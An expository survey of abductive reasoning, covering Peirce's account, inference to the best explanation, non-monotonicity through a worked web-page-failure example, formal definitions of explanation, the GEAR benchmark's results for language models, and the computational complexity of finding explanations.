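# Generating and enumerating abductive explanations: non-monotonic reasoning, the search space and the problem of coverage

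## What abduction is, and how a new fact can remove an explanation

Abduction is inference from an observation to something that would explain it if true. A physician who infers measles from a rash and a fever is using abduction, as is a driver who hears the engine sputter and suspects the fuel. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) named abduction and set out its logical form, and researchers in scientific method, medical diagnosis and artificial intelligence have studied it since. Its conclusions are reasoned guesses. Usually several guesses fit the same observation, and a fact learned later can rule out one that had seemed good. Both features matter to anyone who needs all the plausible explanations or has to judge whether a set of them is complete.

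Peirce set out the form of abduction in the part of a 1903 Harvard lecture printed as *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If some statement A were true, C would be "a matter of course", so there is reason to suspect A. Peirce insisted that this is logical inference, although the reasoner asserts the conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally". In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), he described how surprise starts the process: a phenomenon that breaks an expectation upsets a person's habits of thought and creates the need for a new idea. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models, that abduction also works on unsurprising observations, though they think it is most useful for surprising ones.

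Twenty-five years before the lecture, in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, Peirce had distinguished three kinds of reasoning by rearranging a rule, a case and a result. Suppose the rule is that all the beans from this bag are white, the case is that these beans are from this bag, and the result is that these beans are white. Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case, and the result must be true if they are. Induction infers the rule from the case and the result. If a handful drawn from the bag is white, the rest probably are too. Abduction, which Peirce then called hypothesis, infers the case from the rule and the result. If there are white beans on the table and all the beans in this bag are white, the beans on the table may have come from this bag, but they may equally have come from another.

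The line between abduction and induction is less sharp than the bean example suggests. Igor Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), separates them by what the reasoner appeals to. If we infer that Louise, a Flemish college student, speaks both Dutch and French because 96 per cent of such students do, our reasoning is inductive, since it rests only on a frequency. If we have seen many grey elephants and no others, and conclude that all elephants are grey because that would best explain what we saw, our reasoning is abductive, even though the data are of much the same kind.

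### Finding candidates and choosing among them

Peirce's schema is a test for a candidate, meaning a proposed explanation that nobody has checked yet, but it does not supply one. A already appears in the second premise, so anyone using the schema must have thought of A beforehand. Harry Frankfurt made this objection in 1958, and Douven endorses it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* (2011). Peirce all but conceded the point in the lecture itself, writing that nobody can conjecture A until its entire content is present in that premise.

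Peirce used the word "abduction" for both forming a hypothesis and choosing one, and Salimi and colleagues quote a passage for each use. Mohammadian, in *Abduction*, reads the mature theory as covering both, with generation first and ranking second. Peirce thought people generate hypotheses by instinct, using an evolved talent for guessing. A physicist who meets a new phenomenon could in principle blame the conjunctions of the planets, or a mystical word pronounced by the dowager empress of China. There are "trillions of trillions of hypotheses", yet Peirce thought the physicist gets close to the right one within a dozen guesses at most. Even if he was right about physicists, a talent for guessing the true explanation early does not amount to a way of finding all the plausible ones.

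Peirce proposed using economy to decide which hypotheses to test first. The inquirer ranks them largely by how much money, time and effort it would take to test them. A high rank only moves a hypothesis up the "docket of cases to be tried" and does not guarantee that it is true. In *Pragmatism*, the next part of the same lecture, Peirce would admit as a candidate any hypothesis that explains the facts and can be tested by experiment, unless there is some special reason against it.

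In 1965 Gilbert Harman changed the conclusion of abduction to the claim that the hypothesis is true. He named this reasoning "inference to the best explanation", and its premise is that the hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other. Harman added that the reasoner must first be able to reject all the rival hypotheses, a condition that appears at the head of a chapter of *Inferring and Explaining*. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* raises the worry that in typical cases nobody can do this.

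In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Peter Lipton (2000) restated the rule in a less demanding form, as inference to "the best of the available competing explanations", provided that the best one is good enough. In Lipton's fuller account, as Mohammadian describes it, the pool of potential explanations is enormous and includes many that nobody would take seriously. The reasoner filters them by plausibility, then picks from the few "live options" that remain. The word "competing" matters because a scientist may accept two compatible explanations at once.

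A reasoner can only select an explanation that has already been generated. Bas van Fraassen's well-known complaint is that the one selected may be just "the best of a bad lot". Adding "none of the above" as a candidate guarantees that the list contains the truth, but Douven objects that this catch-all makes no definite predictions, so it will rank very low as an explanation if anyone can rank it at all. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, answers van Fraassen by restricting the rule so that nobody may infer the best explanation without certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available ones. This restriction delays the inference until a fairly late stage of inquiry. It also makes coverage, the share of the fitting explanations that the reasoner has found, close to a premise of the inference.

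### Conclusions that new information can withdraw

Abduction, unlike deduction, is non-monotonic. An inference relation is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. Whenever φ follows from a set of premises Σ, it also follows from Σ ∪ Σ′, for any set of extra premises Σ′. In a mathematical proof, for example, a theorem that follows from five axioms still follows when someone adds a sixth. Under a non-monotonic relation, adding premises can remove a conclusion, and logicians call the conclusions of such a relation defeasible. The definition in *Non-monotonic inference* (2005) makes clear that a conclusion can be lost even if the reasoner keeps all the original premises.

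In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), Christian Strasser and Aldo Antonelli give an example of abduction. A reasoner infers from wet streets that it has probably rained, then recalls that today is street-cleaning day and that the rooftops are dry, and withdraws that conclusion. Dry rooftops are direct evidence against rain, whereas street cleaning leaves rain possible but provides another cause for the wet streets. The reasoner already knew both facts. Strasser and Antonelli distinguish retracting a conclusion because of new information from retracting it after further reasoning about existing information, and a list of explanations can shrink in either way.

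Reasoning is non-monotonic when a new fact can require us to withdraw a conclusion. This differs from fallibility, because a guess can be wrong without any later fact requiring us to withdraw it. *Generating Hypothetical Events for Abductive Inference* (Paul and Frank, 2021) lists non-monotonicity among the things that make abduction hard, but describes it as the fact that even the likeliest explanation may be wrong. That is true of abduction, but it describes fallibility. The paper's example does show non-monotonicity, since wet grass suggests rain until someone learns that the sprinkler was on. Salimi and colleagues class induction as non-monotonic too.

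### A web page that fails to load

A page on some website fails to load on a laptop at home. Four causes are on the table:

- the router is off;
- the internet provider has an outage;
- the laptop has stored a wrong address record for this site (the entry that turns the site's name into the numerical address of its server);
- the site's server is down.

The background knowledge is the facts and rules that the user takes for granted. It includes a rule for each of the four causes, such as "if the router is off, the page fails". The statements of the four causes are the abducibles, which are the statements an explanation is allowed to assume. In the logical sense, as opposed to a probabilistic one, for example, an explanation is a set of abducibles that is consistent with the background knowledge and, together with it, entails the observation.

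Each of the four causes is enough by itself, and more than one can occur on the same evening. Every non-empty subset of the four is therefore an explanation, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 explanations. Most include more causes than they need. For example, a router that is off and a server that is down together explain the failure, but either would be enough. An explanation is minimal if removing any part of it means it no longer entails the observation. Only the 4 single causes are minimal explanations.

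Now the user tries another site on the same laptop, and it loads. No site would load there if the router were off or the provider were down, so this rules out every set that includes either cause, which is 12 of the 15. Next, a friend in another town opens the site that failed for the user. The friend couldn't do that if the site's server were down, so every set that includes that cause is ruled out too.

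| What the user has learned so far | Explanations | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The page fails to load | 15 | Router off; provider outage; wrong address record; server down |
| Another site loads on the same laptop | 3 | Wrong address record; server down |
| A friend elsewhere can open the site | 1 | Wrong address record |

The order of the tests makes no difference to where they end. With the friend's report first, the count runs 15, 7, 1.

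### Three ways in which the set changes

In both tests, the new fact and the rules together contradicted an assumption, which ruled out every set containing it. A superset of a set ruled out this way cannot replace it, because the superset contains the same contradicted assumption.

A new fact can also make an explanation unnecessary while leaving it consistent. Suppose that, before either test, the provider confirms an outage in the user's street. The failure of the page then follows from the background knowledge, which now includes the outage, with nothing assumed. The empty set becomes the only minimal explanation, and none of the four single causes is minimal any longer. The router may well be off, but the dead page is no longer a reason to think so. Paul and Frank's sprinkler is another example, since rain and a sprinkler can both wet the same lawn, and the sprinkler makes the rain unnecessary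 without ruling it out.

A new fact can also make only part of an explanation unnecessary. If the house has a mobile backup line, a provider outage stops the page from loading only if the backup has failed too. The minimal explanation involving the provider is then the pair of an outage and a failed backup. If the user finds the backup's SIM card lying on the desk, the backup's failure no longer has to be assumed, so the outage alone is enough and the pair is no longer minimal.

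New knowledge can also add explanations. After the two tests, only the wrong address record was left. Suppose the user then reads that a certain browser extension, which may or may not be active on the laptop, blocks this site. This adds a new abducible with its own rule. Neither test rules it out, because the extension lets other sites through and does not run on the friend's machine. The count rises from 1 to 3, of which 2 are minimal. The 1 in the last row of the table therefore counted only the explanations that four abducibles could express, and the user had not necessarily found the cause. If the extension had been on the list from the start without a rule, learning the rule alone would have added the explanation.

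The deduction inside each check stays monotonic. "The router is off" entailed the failure of the page before the second site loaded, and it still does. The instability comes from the conditions in the definition. Write T for the background knowledge, E for the explanation and O for the observation. The first condition is that T ∪ E entails O. As T grows, this can become true but never stop being true, which is how new facts create explanations. The other two conditions require that something does not follow. Consistency requires that T ∪ E does not entail a contradiction, and minimality requires that O does not follow from T and only part of E. Because more premises mean more consequences, adding to T can violate either condition but can never restore it.

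This method treats each new fact as background. Sometimes the new fact also needs explaining, and a candidate explanation can fail because it doesn't explain it. Ignaz Semmelweis, looking for the cause of childbed fever in a nineteenth-century hospital, noticed that almost all the cases came from one of its two maternity wards. Lipton points out that poor diet and an epidemic in the district were logically compatible with this fact. They failed as explanations because they did not differ between the wards, so they did not explain why one ward had almost all the cases.

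A new fact can change which explanation a person accepts without ruling out any candidate. In Douven's example, Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship, and someone has just seen them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. We then learn that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss, and the inference may no longer hold. A reconciliation is still consistent with everything known and would still explain the jogging, but it now has a serious rival. Because that rival was possible from the start, a person who had listed both explanations would only have to reorder them, rather than start again as they would if they had kept only the best one.

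### Too many to list, and none to throw away

Anyone who wants the full set of explanations faces two difficulties. The first is their number. Four causes gave 15 explanations, and each further cause that suffices by itself doubles the total and adds one. Keeping only the minimal explanations greatly reduced the number here because each cause sufficed by itself. Where explanations need several assumptions at once, there can be many minimal ones too.

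The other difficulty is that no candidate can be discarded for good on present evidence. One that fits but ranks low may later rank first, as with Tim and Harry. One that contradicts the background knowledge is ruled out only while that knowledge is accepted. If the second site had in fact loaded from a copy stored on the laptop, its loading was no evidence about the router or the provider, and there are again seven possible explanations instead of one. A similar case arose in the nineteenth century, when the orbit of Uranus departed from prediction. The prediction rested on Newton's theory and, Douven notes, on the assumption that the solar system held no further planets. While astronomers accepted that assumption, an eighth planet was not a candidate. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently dropped the assumption and proposed an eighth planet, and not much later astronomers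 found Neptune.

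## Defining what counts as an explanation and when two are the same

What counts as a candidate explanation depends on what the reasoner takes for granted, as the case of Neptune shows. A request for "all plausible explanations" has no definite answer until whoever makes it has fixed the observations to explain, the background knowledge, the vocabulary of abducibles, and a test for whether two explanations are the same.

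Each choice changes the count for the web page that fails to load. With four possible causes and one observation, there were 15 explanations, 4 of them minimal. If the user also wants to explain why every other site fails on the laptop, an explanation must include the router or the provider, which leaves 12, 2 of them minimal. If the user instead accepts as background that another site loads, 3 remain. Adding the browser extension to the vocabulary, along with its rule, raises the original 15 to 31. The 4 minimal explanations become 3 if explanations count as the same when they imply the same results for both of the user's tests, trying another site and asking a friend elsewhere. "Router off" and "provider outage" then count as one explanation, because both imply that the other site will fail and the friend will succeed.

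*Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (2026) describes the usual formal setting of logic-based abduction, which consists of a theory of background knowledge, an observation, and a predefined set of hypotheses. In this setting, there is no need to state when two explanations are the same, because each is a set of symbols, and two sets are the same if they have the same members.

Ordinary language leaves much more open to interpretation. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of hypothesis discovery with language models, gives the example "Sam is a dragon". A reader with English common sense about dragons concludes that Sam is dangerous, while one with Chinese common sense concludes that Sam brings good fortune and a rich harvest. The first reader could therefore use the sentence to explain why a village fled, and the second to explain why its granary is full.

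### Four definitions of an explanation

| Definition | A candidate is an explanation if | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment plus consistency | Together with the background knowledge, it entails the observation without contradiction | Problems with strict rules that someone has written down |
| Set covering | For every finding, it includes a cause that may produce that finding | Diagnosis, where causes do not always have their usual effects |
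| Probability above a threshold | Its probability, given the observations, exceeds a chosen value | Problems with usable frequencies |
| Reproducing program | It returns the recorded output for every recorded input | Learning rules from examples |

In the 1980s David Poole and colleagues built Theorist, a program that used the logical definition to construct explanations from a fixed stock of hypotheses. Abductive logic programming, a later framework, works with a program of if-then rules, a list of abducibles, and integrity constraints, which are conditions that no explanation may break. Suppose the rules make someone a US citizen if they were born in the United States, if they were born abroad and later became a resident and were naturalised, or if they were born abroad to a citizen mother and were registered. The program also records that John's mother is a citizen, and a constraint forbids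 assuming that John is a US resident. "John is a citizen" then has two minimal explanations, that he was born in the United States or that he was born abroad and registered. Naturalisation would also entail his citizenship, but it requires assuming that he is a resident, which the constraint forbids.

*Compilability of Abduction* points out that verifying a single explanation takes two checks, one for implication and one for consistency. He and Chen's formula for generating a hypothesis h from observations o₁ to oₙ, h ⊨ o₁ ∧ … ∧ oₙ, includes only the implication check. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so by that formula "the router is both on and off" would explain any observation, including the dead page.

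The count also depends on whether an explanation may contain negations, which propositional logic allows but logic programming usually does not. If the user may also assume that a cause is absent, each of the four causes can be present, absent or unmentioned. Then 3⁴ − 2⁴ = 65 sets explain the dead page, though still only 4 are minimal.

Entailment is too strict a requirement for much of medicine, because a disease often fails to produce one of its symptoms. The set-covering model of diagnosis, from Reggia and colleagues in the early 1980s, does not require it. *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Peng and Reggia, 1986) defines a problem as a set of disorders, a set of manifestations, a relation that links each disorder to the manifestations it *may* cause, and the set M⁺ of manifestations present in this case. A set of disorders D₁ is a cover if M⁺ ⊆ effects(D₁), where effects(D₁) is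 the set of manifestations that at least one disorder in D₁ may cause.

In Peng and Reggia's worked example, a patient has two manifestations. Disorder d₁ may cause both, d₂ only one of them, d₃ only the other, and d₄ neither. Of the 16 possible sets of disorders, 10 are covers. Only 5 of these are "relevant", meaning they leave out d₄. Only 2 are "irredundant", {d₁} and {d₂, d₃}, because any other cover can lose a member and still be a cover. Peng and Reggia count the irredundant covers as the explanations and use "minimal" for the cover with the fewest disorders, here {d₁}. *Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal. The web page example uses "minimal" to mean subset-minimal, which corresponds to Peng and Reggia's "irredundant".

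Under this definition, the absence of a manifestation never rules out a cover, because the disorder might not have caused it this time. If a second site loaded, that would eliminate 12 of the 15 logical explanations of the dead page but none of the covers, though it could make some covers less probable. In 1991 Tom Bylander and colleagues generalised the model by allowing any function from sets of hypotheses to the data they explain. Two hypotheses can then together explain data that neither explains alone, or cancel each other out.

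Poole's probabilistic Horn abduction keeps entailment and attaches probabilities to the abducibles. *Representing Bayesian Networks within Probabilistic Horn Abduction* (1991) assumes that the explanations of an observation are covering, so that no possibility is missing, and disjoint, so that no two are true together. The probability of the observation is then the sum of the probabilities of its explanations. The four causes of the dead page are not disjoint, since the router may be off while the server is down. Peng and Reggia make hypotheses disjoint by reading each one as a claim that its disorders are present and all others are absent. "Router off" then means that the router is off and nothing else is wrong, whereas the logical definition leaves open whether the other causes are present.

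When hypotheses are disjoint, a probability threshold limits how many can qualify. For example, at most 19 can each have a probability above 0.05. Peng and Reggia later proposed applying the threshold to the whole list in *A comfort measure for diagnostic problem solving* (1989), where a solution is the smallest set of hypotheses whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen level. But a threshold alone does not require a hypothesis to explain anything, and it favours vague hypotheses. "The patient is ill" is more probable than any particular diagnosis of a cough and breathlessness, but it is of little use to the physician.

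When observations are pairs of inputs and outputs, the explanation can be a program. The candidates are all the programs in the chosen language, and there are infinitely many. A table of the recorded pairs always qualifies as an explanation, so this definition needs a further condition to exclude candidates that merely repeat the data.

### Consistent candidates and plausible ones

The word "consistent" has two meanings in this literature. In logic, a candidate is consistent if it does not contradict the background knowledge. "The neighbour's cat is asleep" is consistent with everything the user knows about the dead page, but explains none of those facts. In work on programs, a consistent candidate is one that reproduces every observation, so it meets the whole definition of an explanation.

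A candidate can be consistent in both senses and still be too improbable to deserve attention. All ten of Peng and Reggia's covers account for the patient's findings, even the one in which the patient has all four disorders.

Simplicity is also not a reliable guide to plausibility. In the same example, d₁ has a prior probability of 0.01 and rarely causes either finding, while d₂ and d₃ have priors of 0.1 and 0.2 and usually cause their respective findings. Peng and Reggia calculate a relative likelihood of 0.00004 for d₁ alone and 0.013 for d₂ and d₃ together, about 300 times as high, so a list restricted to the smallest cover would leave out the most probable one.

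### Four tests for a duplicate

Counting explanations requires deciding which candidates repeat earlier ones. Every measure of uniqueness, the share of proposals that are not repeats, depends on that decision, including the HypoSpace benchmark's. There are four common tests for repeats. For candidates in a formal language, each test merges everything the previous one merges, and usually more.

**Identical text** is the easiest test to apply, but it overcounts because it treats "the router is off" and "the router is switched off" as two candidates. In ordinary language it can also undercount, because one sentence can express more than one explanation, as "Sam is a dragon" shows.

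A program can test whether two explanations are the same by rewriting each in a standard form, for example by sorting its parts and renaming its variables, and then comparing the results. Sorting makes "server down and router off" identical to "router off and server down". The test detects only the equivalences that its rewriting rules cover.

**Logical equivalence.** Two candidates are equivalent if each entails the other. For example, "the router is off or the server is down, and the router is off or the server is up" is equivalent to "the router is off". In propositional logic, equivalence can be checked with a solver, a program that decides exactly whether logical constraints can hold together. If the candidates are programs, no algorithm can do so in every case. Using background knowledge in the check needs care because it can make a cause and its effect equivalent. If the user knows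 that the router is off exactly when a certain fuse has blown, then "the router is off" and "the fuse has blown" are equivalent given that knowledge, although the blown fuse is what turns the router off.

Two candidate explanations can count as the same if they make identical predictions, meaning that they give the same output on every input in a chosen sample. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *GEAR* (General Evaluation for Abductive Reasoning), a framework for scoring sets of hypotheses. In one of their examples, the observations are the pairs (1, 1), (10, 1) and (100, 1). Reversing the digits fits all three, and so do x/x and the constant 1. The number of distinct explanations depends on the sample. If it contains only powers of ten, all three rules return 1 and count as one explanation. Adding the input 12 separates digit reversal, which returns 21, from the other two, which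 still return 1. Adding 0 separates those two, because x/x is undefined there.

Comparing predictions works well for choosing the next experiment, since no experiment in the sample could distinguish the candidates that this test treats as the same. It works less well for choosing a repair. "Router off" and "provider outage" may predict that the same sites will load, but only the outage is a reason to call the provider.

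Two explanations can also differ by degrees. In *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) show that deciding whether a problem has two explanations that differ by at least a given amount is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This holds even when all the background rules have the form "x implies y".

### Ways to check a candidate

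Running code gives the most dependable check, because the same program on the same input normally gives the same answer. But a run can fail to finish, as when some generated programs in GEAR's tests on grid puzzles went into infinite loops or ran out of memory. A run also checks the program only on the inputs that someone tries. If the candidate began as a sentence, the run tests its translation into code, not the sentence itself. GEAR prompts for a one-sentence hypothesis along with a function, but the score depends only on the function.

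A solver can check entailment and consistency exactly, so its mistakes come from the encoding. If the encoding leaves out a rule, a good explanation can fail the check. Researchers have used language models to translate text into logic for a solver, but He and Chen note that the tests have mostly used benchmarks such as ProofWriter and FOLIO, whose sentences are already close to logic ("Eric is young"). They consider it unclear whether the translation would be reliable on everyday text.

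An entailment model is a classifier trained to predict whether one text follows from another. It accepts ordinary sentences, so they need no formal encoding. But it can wrongly report entailment when two texts share wording, and it returns a score without a proof. When it rejects a candidate explanation, the user cannot tell whether the explanation is bad or the model lacked background knowledge that both texts leave unstated.

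A language-model judge has more of that background knowledge and can assess almost any candidate. He and Chen describe such judging, like human judging, as subjective and prone to inconsistency. A judge also has to work out what would follow if an explanation were true, even when it is false. He and Chen report a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues in which language models applied factual rules almost perfectly but did far worse with counterfactual ones. A judge with that weakness could reject an unfamiliar explanation by reasoning from its existing assumptions instead of from the candidate. Models have improved a great deal since then, so anyone relying on a current judge would need to test it for this weakness.

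### GEAR's measures

GEAR uses code to check its candidates and predictions to compare them. It needs no reference answer. Let S be a sample of inputs, and let P_f be the set of all pairs (in, f(in)) for the inputs in S on which program f returns an answer. He and colleagues then define four quantities:

- **Consistency:** f(inᵢ) = outᵢ for every observation.
- **Generalizability:** G(f) = |P_f| / |S|, the share of the sample for which f returns an answer.
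- **γ-diversity:** γ = |⋃ P_f| / |S|, where the union runs over all the candidates. This is the average number of different predictions per input. With m candidates that answer every input, it lies between 1 and m.
- **β-diversity:** the average, over all pairs of candidates, of 1 − |Pᵢ ∩ Pⱼ| / |Pᵢ ∪ Pⱼ|. It is 0 if all candidates predict the same and 1 if no two share a prediction.

For example, suppose one program returns 1, 2 and 3 on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and another returns 1, 2 and 2. Together they make four distinct predictions and share two of them, so γ = 4/3 and β = 1 − 2/4 = 1/2.

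Of the two diversity measures, β can change while γ stays the same. If three of four candidates are identical and the fourth disagrees with them on every input, there are two predictions per input, so γ = 2, and three of the six pairs differ, so β = 1/2. If the four are instead two pairs of identical candidates, and the pairs disagree on every input, γ is still 2 but four of the six pairs differ, so β = 2/3. Neither measure gives coverage, because GEAR has no list of all the programs that fit.

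Generalizability is meant to count against lookup tables. For the pairs (1, 1), (10, 1) and (100, 1), He and colleagues rank four explanations from least to most general: a table of the three pairs, digit reversal (which works on whole numbers), x/x (which works on every real number except 0) and the constant 1. The ranking depends on the setting. In a programming task, digit reversal also works on strings and lists, which makes it more general than x/x. Even for numbers the argument is loose, because digit reversal works on 0, where x/x is undefined. This is one reason to measure generality on a fixed, finite sample, as GEAR does in practice.

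### GEAR's experiment

He and colleagues took 100 problems from each of four benchmarks. In LIST FUNCTIONS, the task is to find a rule that transforms lists of integers. In ACRE, it is to work out which objects switch on a light. MINI-ARC and ARC-2025 consist of puzzles in which a rule turns one coloured grid into another. They varied the number of observations given to the models from one to four (two to four for ACRE), which turned the 400 original problems into 1,500. The samples for comparing predictions ranged from 767 grids for MINI-ARC to 14,101 lists for LIST FUNCTIONS.

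Each of nine language models first proposed one hypothesis as a Python function. It then received a list of its earlier hypotheses and had to propose another that fitted the observations and rested on a different principle. The model repeated this step until it had produced three "bad" candidates. A candidate was bad if it could not run as code, contradicted an observation, or was not novel, meaning that its predictions matched those of an earlier candidate on at least 80% of the sample inputs.

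A new rule can fail the test without closely resembling any single earlier candidate, because its output may match a different one on each input. On ACRE, where the light is either on or off, the test allows at most five novel candidates per run, however many different rules fit, as long as every candidate outputs "on" or "off". To be novel, a candidate must differ from all earlier ones on more than a fifth of the inputs. Once two candidates differ on an input, both possible outputs have been used, and no later candidate can be new on that input. Each novel candidate after the first therefore uses up more than a fifth of the inputs, so there can be at most four of them.

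The nine models produced 50,340 candidates, of which 17,835 (35%) were consistent with the observations, 28,159 contradicted at least one observation, and 4,346 did not follow the required format. The number of near-repeats can be estimated from the stopping rule. Nine models on 1,500 problems make 13,500 runs. If each run ended with exactly three bad candidates, 40,500 candidates were bad and the other 9,840, fewer than one per run, were both consistent and novel. Nearly 8,000 of the consistent candidates would then be near-repeats.

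The averages over the four benchmarks were as follows for eight of the models. The ninth, Llama-3.1-8B, rarely produced code in the required format.

| Model | Share of candidates consistent | γ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 72% | 2.27 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 67% | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 23% | 1.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18% | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 1.18 | 0.27 |
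| NextCoder-7B | 7% | 1.14 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5% | 1.07 | 0.19 |

The averages don't show how much results differ between tasks. For o1, 97% of candidates were consistent on ACRE but only 35% on ARC-2025. He and colleagues conclude that model size is only weakly linked to diversity, and Qwen2.5-7B does have a higher β than Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger. But the diversity scores are based only on consistent candidates, so the smaller models' scores come from the few problems where those models found any. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

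When the models had more observations to fit, both diversity measures fell while the share of consistent candidates stayed about the same. He and colleagues infer that repetition, more than inconsistency, made these runs end sooner.

### The case against a single reference answer

Most benchmarks for abduction score a candidate against one annotated answer, either by comparing the wording or testing it on held-out examples. He et al. found that this marks about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. Suppose an annotator had digit reversal in mind for the pairs (1, 1), (10, 1) and (100, 1), and the held-out example is (12, 21). The constant 1 and x/x both fail, although they fit every pair the model saw.

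To study this, they tested the 17,835 consistent candidates on one to four held-out observations from the same problems. Fewer candidates passed as the number of held-out observations rose, but some passed even with four. The candidates that passed also disagreed with each other. On ACRE, those that passed with four held-out observations still made about 1.5 different predictions per input, so the held-out observations had not singled out the annotated answer either.

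A candidate that fails on a hidden observation is wrong about the rule behind the data, so the benchmark is right to reject it if the aim is to find that rule. But the rejection is a mistake if the aim is to measure how well a model lists the explanations available to it, because the hidden observation is new evidence, which can overturn any abductive conclusion.

Comparing the wording is an even stricter test. He and Chen describe DEER, a benchmark of 1,200 pairs of facts and expert-written rules that scores a hypothesis by how closely its words match the expert's. A good rival explanation will usually use different words and so score poorly. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores models on how many of the true hypotheses they recover. On the harder synthetic tasks, the best combination of model and method recovered 38.8%. A list of true hypotheses makes it possible to calculate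 this rate, but the rate gives no credit for a candidate that fits the data and is not on the list.

GEAR uses "equally plausible" generously, to mean little more than that the candidates fit the observations. Suppose several programs all return 1 for the inputs 1, 10 and 100, but for everything else one returns 7, another 8, another 9, and so on. They are all consistent and fully general, and together they have nearly the highest possible diversity, yet nobody would take them seriously. GEAR's prompt forbids hard-coded answers, but its formulas don't penalise them. The 80% is therefore best read as the share of *fitting* candidates that a reference answer rejects, and it doesn't measure how many of those a sensible person would call plausible.

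Some evidence suggests that GEAR's scores measure more than variety. When He and colleagues compared two consistent candidates, the one that scored higher on generalizability and added diversity was more likely to fit the hidden observations in most settings, though this advantage shrank as they added more hidden observations. They also used the scores to train models.

### Carrying the method over to ordinary language

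He and colleagues list four things that GEAR needs in any domain: a measure of size, a sample of inputs, a way to work out what each hypothesis predicts, and a test of whether two predictions mean the same. All four are fairly easy to provide for programs. For the dead web page, the sample would be a list of questions such as "Would another site load on this laptop?" and "Are the router's lights on?" Without the second question, "router off" and "provider outage" might count as one explanation, so the list must be long and varied enough to separate hypotheses that differ in ways that matter. The number of questions is also too crude a measure of size, because ten questions about different websites may test less than one about the router.

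A person or a program then has to answer each question, assuming that a given hypothesis is true. A language model can do this, but its answers may vary between runs, so He and colleagues suggest calibrating it, giving it tools and sampling it repeatedly. The answers must also be compared to see whether they make the same prediction. "It would load" and "the site would come up as normal" are the same prediction, while "it would load, but slowly" may or may not be. He and colleagues see reliable deduction and reliable judgement of sameness as the main obstacle to using GEAR on ordinary language.

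## How many explanations there can be, and how hard they are to list

With n abducibles there are 2ⁿ sets of assumptions to consider. The four causes of the dead web page give 16 sets, twenty causes give 1,048,576 and thirty give over a billion. If explanations may also contain negations, the number rises to 3ⁿ, which is about 3.5 billion for twenty causes.

How many of these sets are explanations depends on the rules. If any one of twenty causes is enough, every set except the empty one is an explanation, but only 20 are minimal. If a building instead loses water pressure when at least ten of its twenty pumps fail, any ten failures explain the loss. There are then 616,666 explanations, of which 184,756 are minimal, so keeping only the minimal ones shortens the list by a factor of just over three. Twenty abducibles can never have more minimal explanations than this, because no minimal explanation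 contains another, and a theorem Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 limits any such collection of sets drawn from twenty items to 184,756 members.

More ordinary rules also produce long lists. If a patient has ten symptoms, and each has two possible causes that no other symptom shares, a minimal explanation picks one cause per symptom, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal explanations. Each additional such symptom doubles the number.

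Limiting the size of an explanation reduces the number of candidates. A system of 1,000 parts has 1,000 possible single faults, 499,500 double faults and 166,167,000 triple faults. A program that checks a thousand candidates a second would take about eight minutes to check the double faults, 46 hours for the triple faults and about 16 months for the 41 billion quadruple faults. Stopping at three faults makes the search feasible but misses every larger explanation, and a larger one may be more likely, as it was for Peng and Reggia's patient.

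### Checking a candidate

These counts do not settle how hard the problem is, because there may be faster methods than going through every set. Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time to solve them must grow, in the worst case, as they get bigger. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

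NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, the question of whether a given set of logical statements can all be true together. The proof is an assignment of true and false that makes them all true. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, which means that every other question in NP translates into it, so a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for all of them. The class coNP is defined the same way, except that every "no" has the short proof.

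Checking a candidate explanation means testing whether it is consistent with the background knowledge, which is an NP question, and whether it entails the observation, which is a coNP question because one situation in which the background knowledge and the candidate are true and the observation is false is enough to refute it. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (Thomas and Vollmer, 2010) reports that Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1995 that the combined check is complete for Dᴾ, the class of problems that pair an NP question with a coNP question. In practice, the check takes two calls to a solver. Checking that the explanation is minimal adds one entailment test for each assumption, to see whether the observation still follows without it. Consistency needs no second test, since dropping an assumption cannot create a contradiction.

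### Deciding whether there is any explanation

Producing one explanation is enough to show that an observation has one. Unlike a proof for an NP question, though, the explanation is itself hard to check. Complexity theorists analyze such questions using an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from a given class in a single step. The class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, consists of the questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time using an NP oracle. Eiter and Gottlob proved that deciding whether an explanation exists is complete for this class. The difficulty comes from two nested searches, one for a set of assumptions and, inside it, one for a situation in which those assumptions fail to produce the observation.

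They also classified the problem of deciding whether every explanation contains a particular assumption. It is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of complements of problems in Σ₂ᵖ, because a single explanation without the assumption proves that the answer is no. One can test this by removing the assumption from the abducibles and checking whether the observation still has an explanation. The answer can be useful long before all the explanations have been listed. If every explanation of a patient's findings includes an infection, the physician can act on the infection without knowing the rest.

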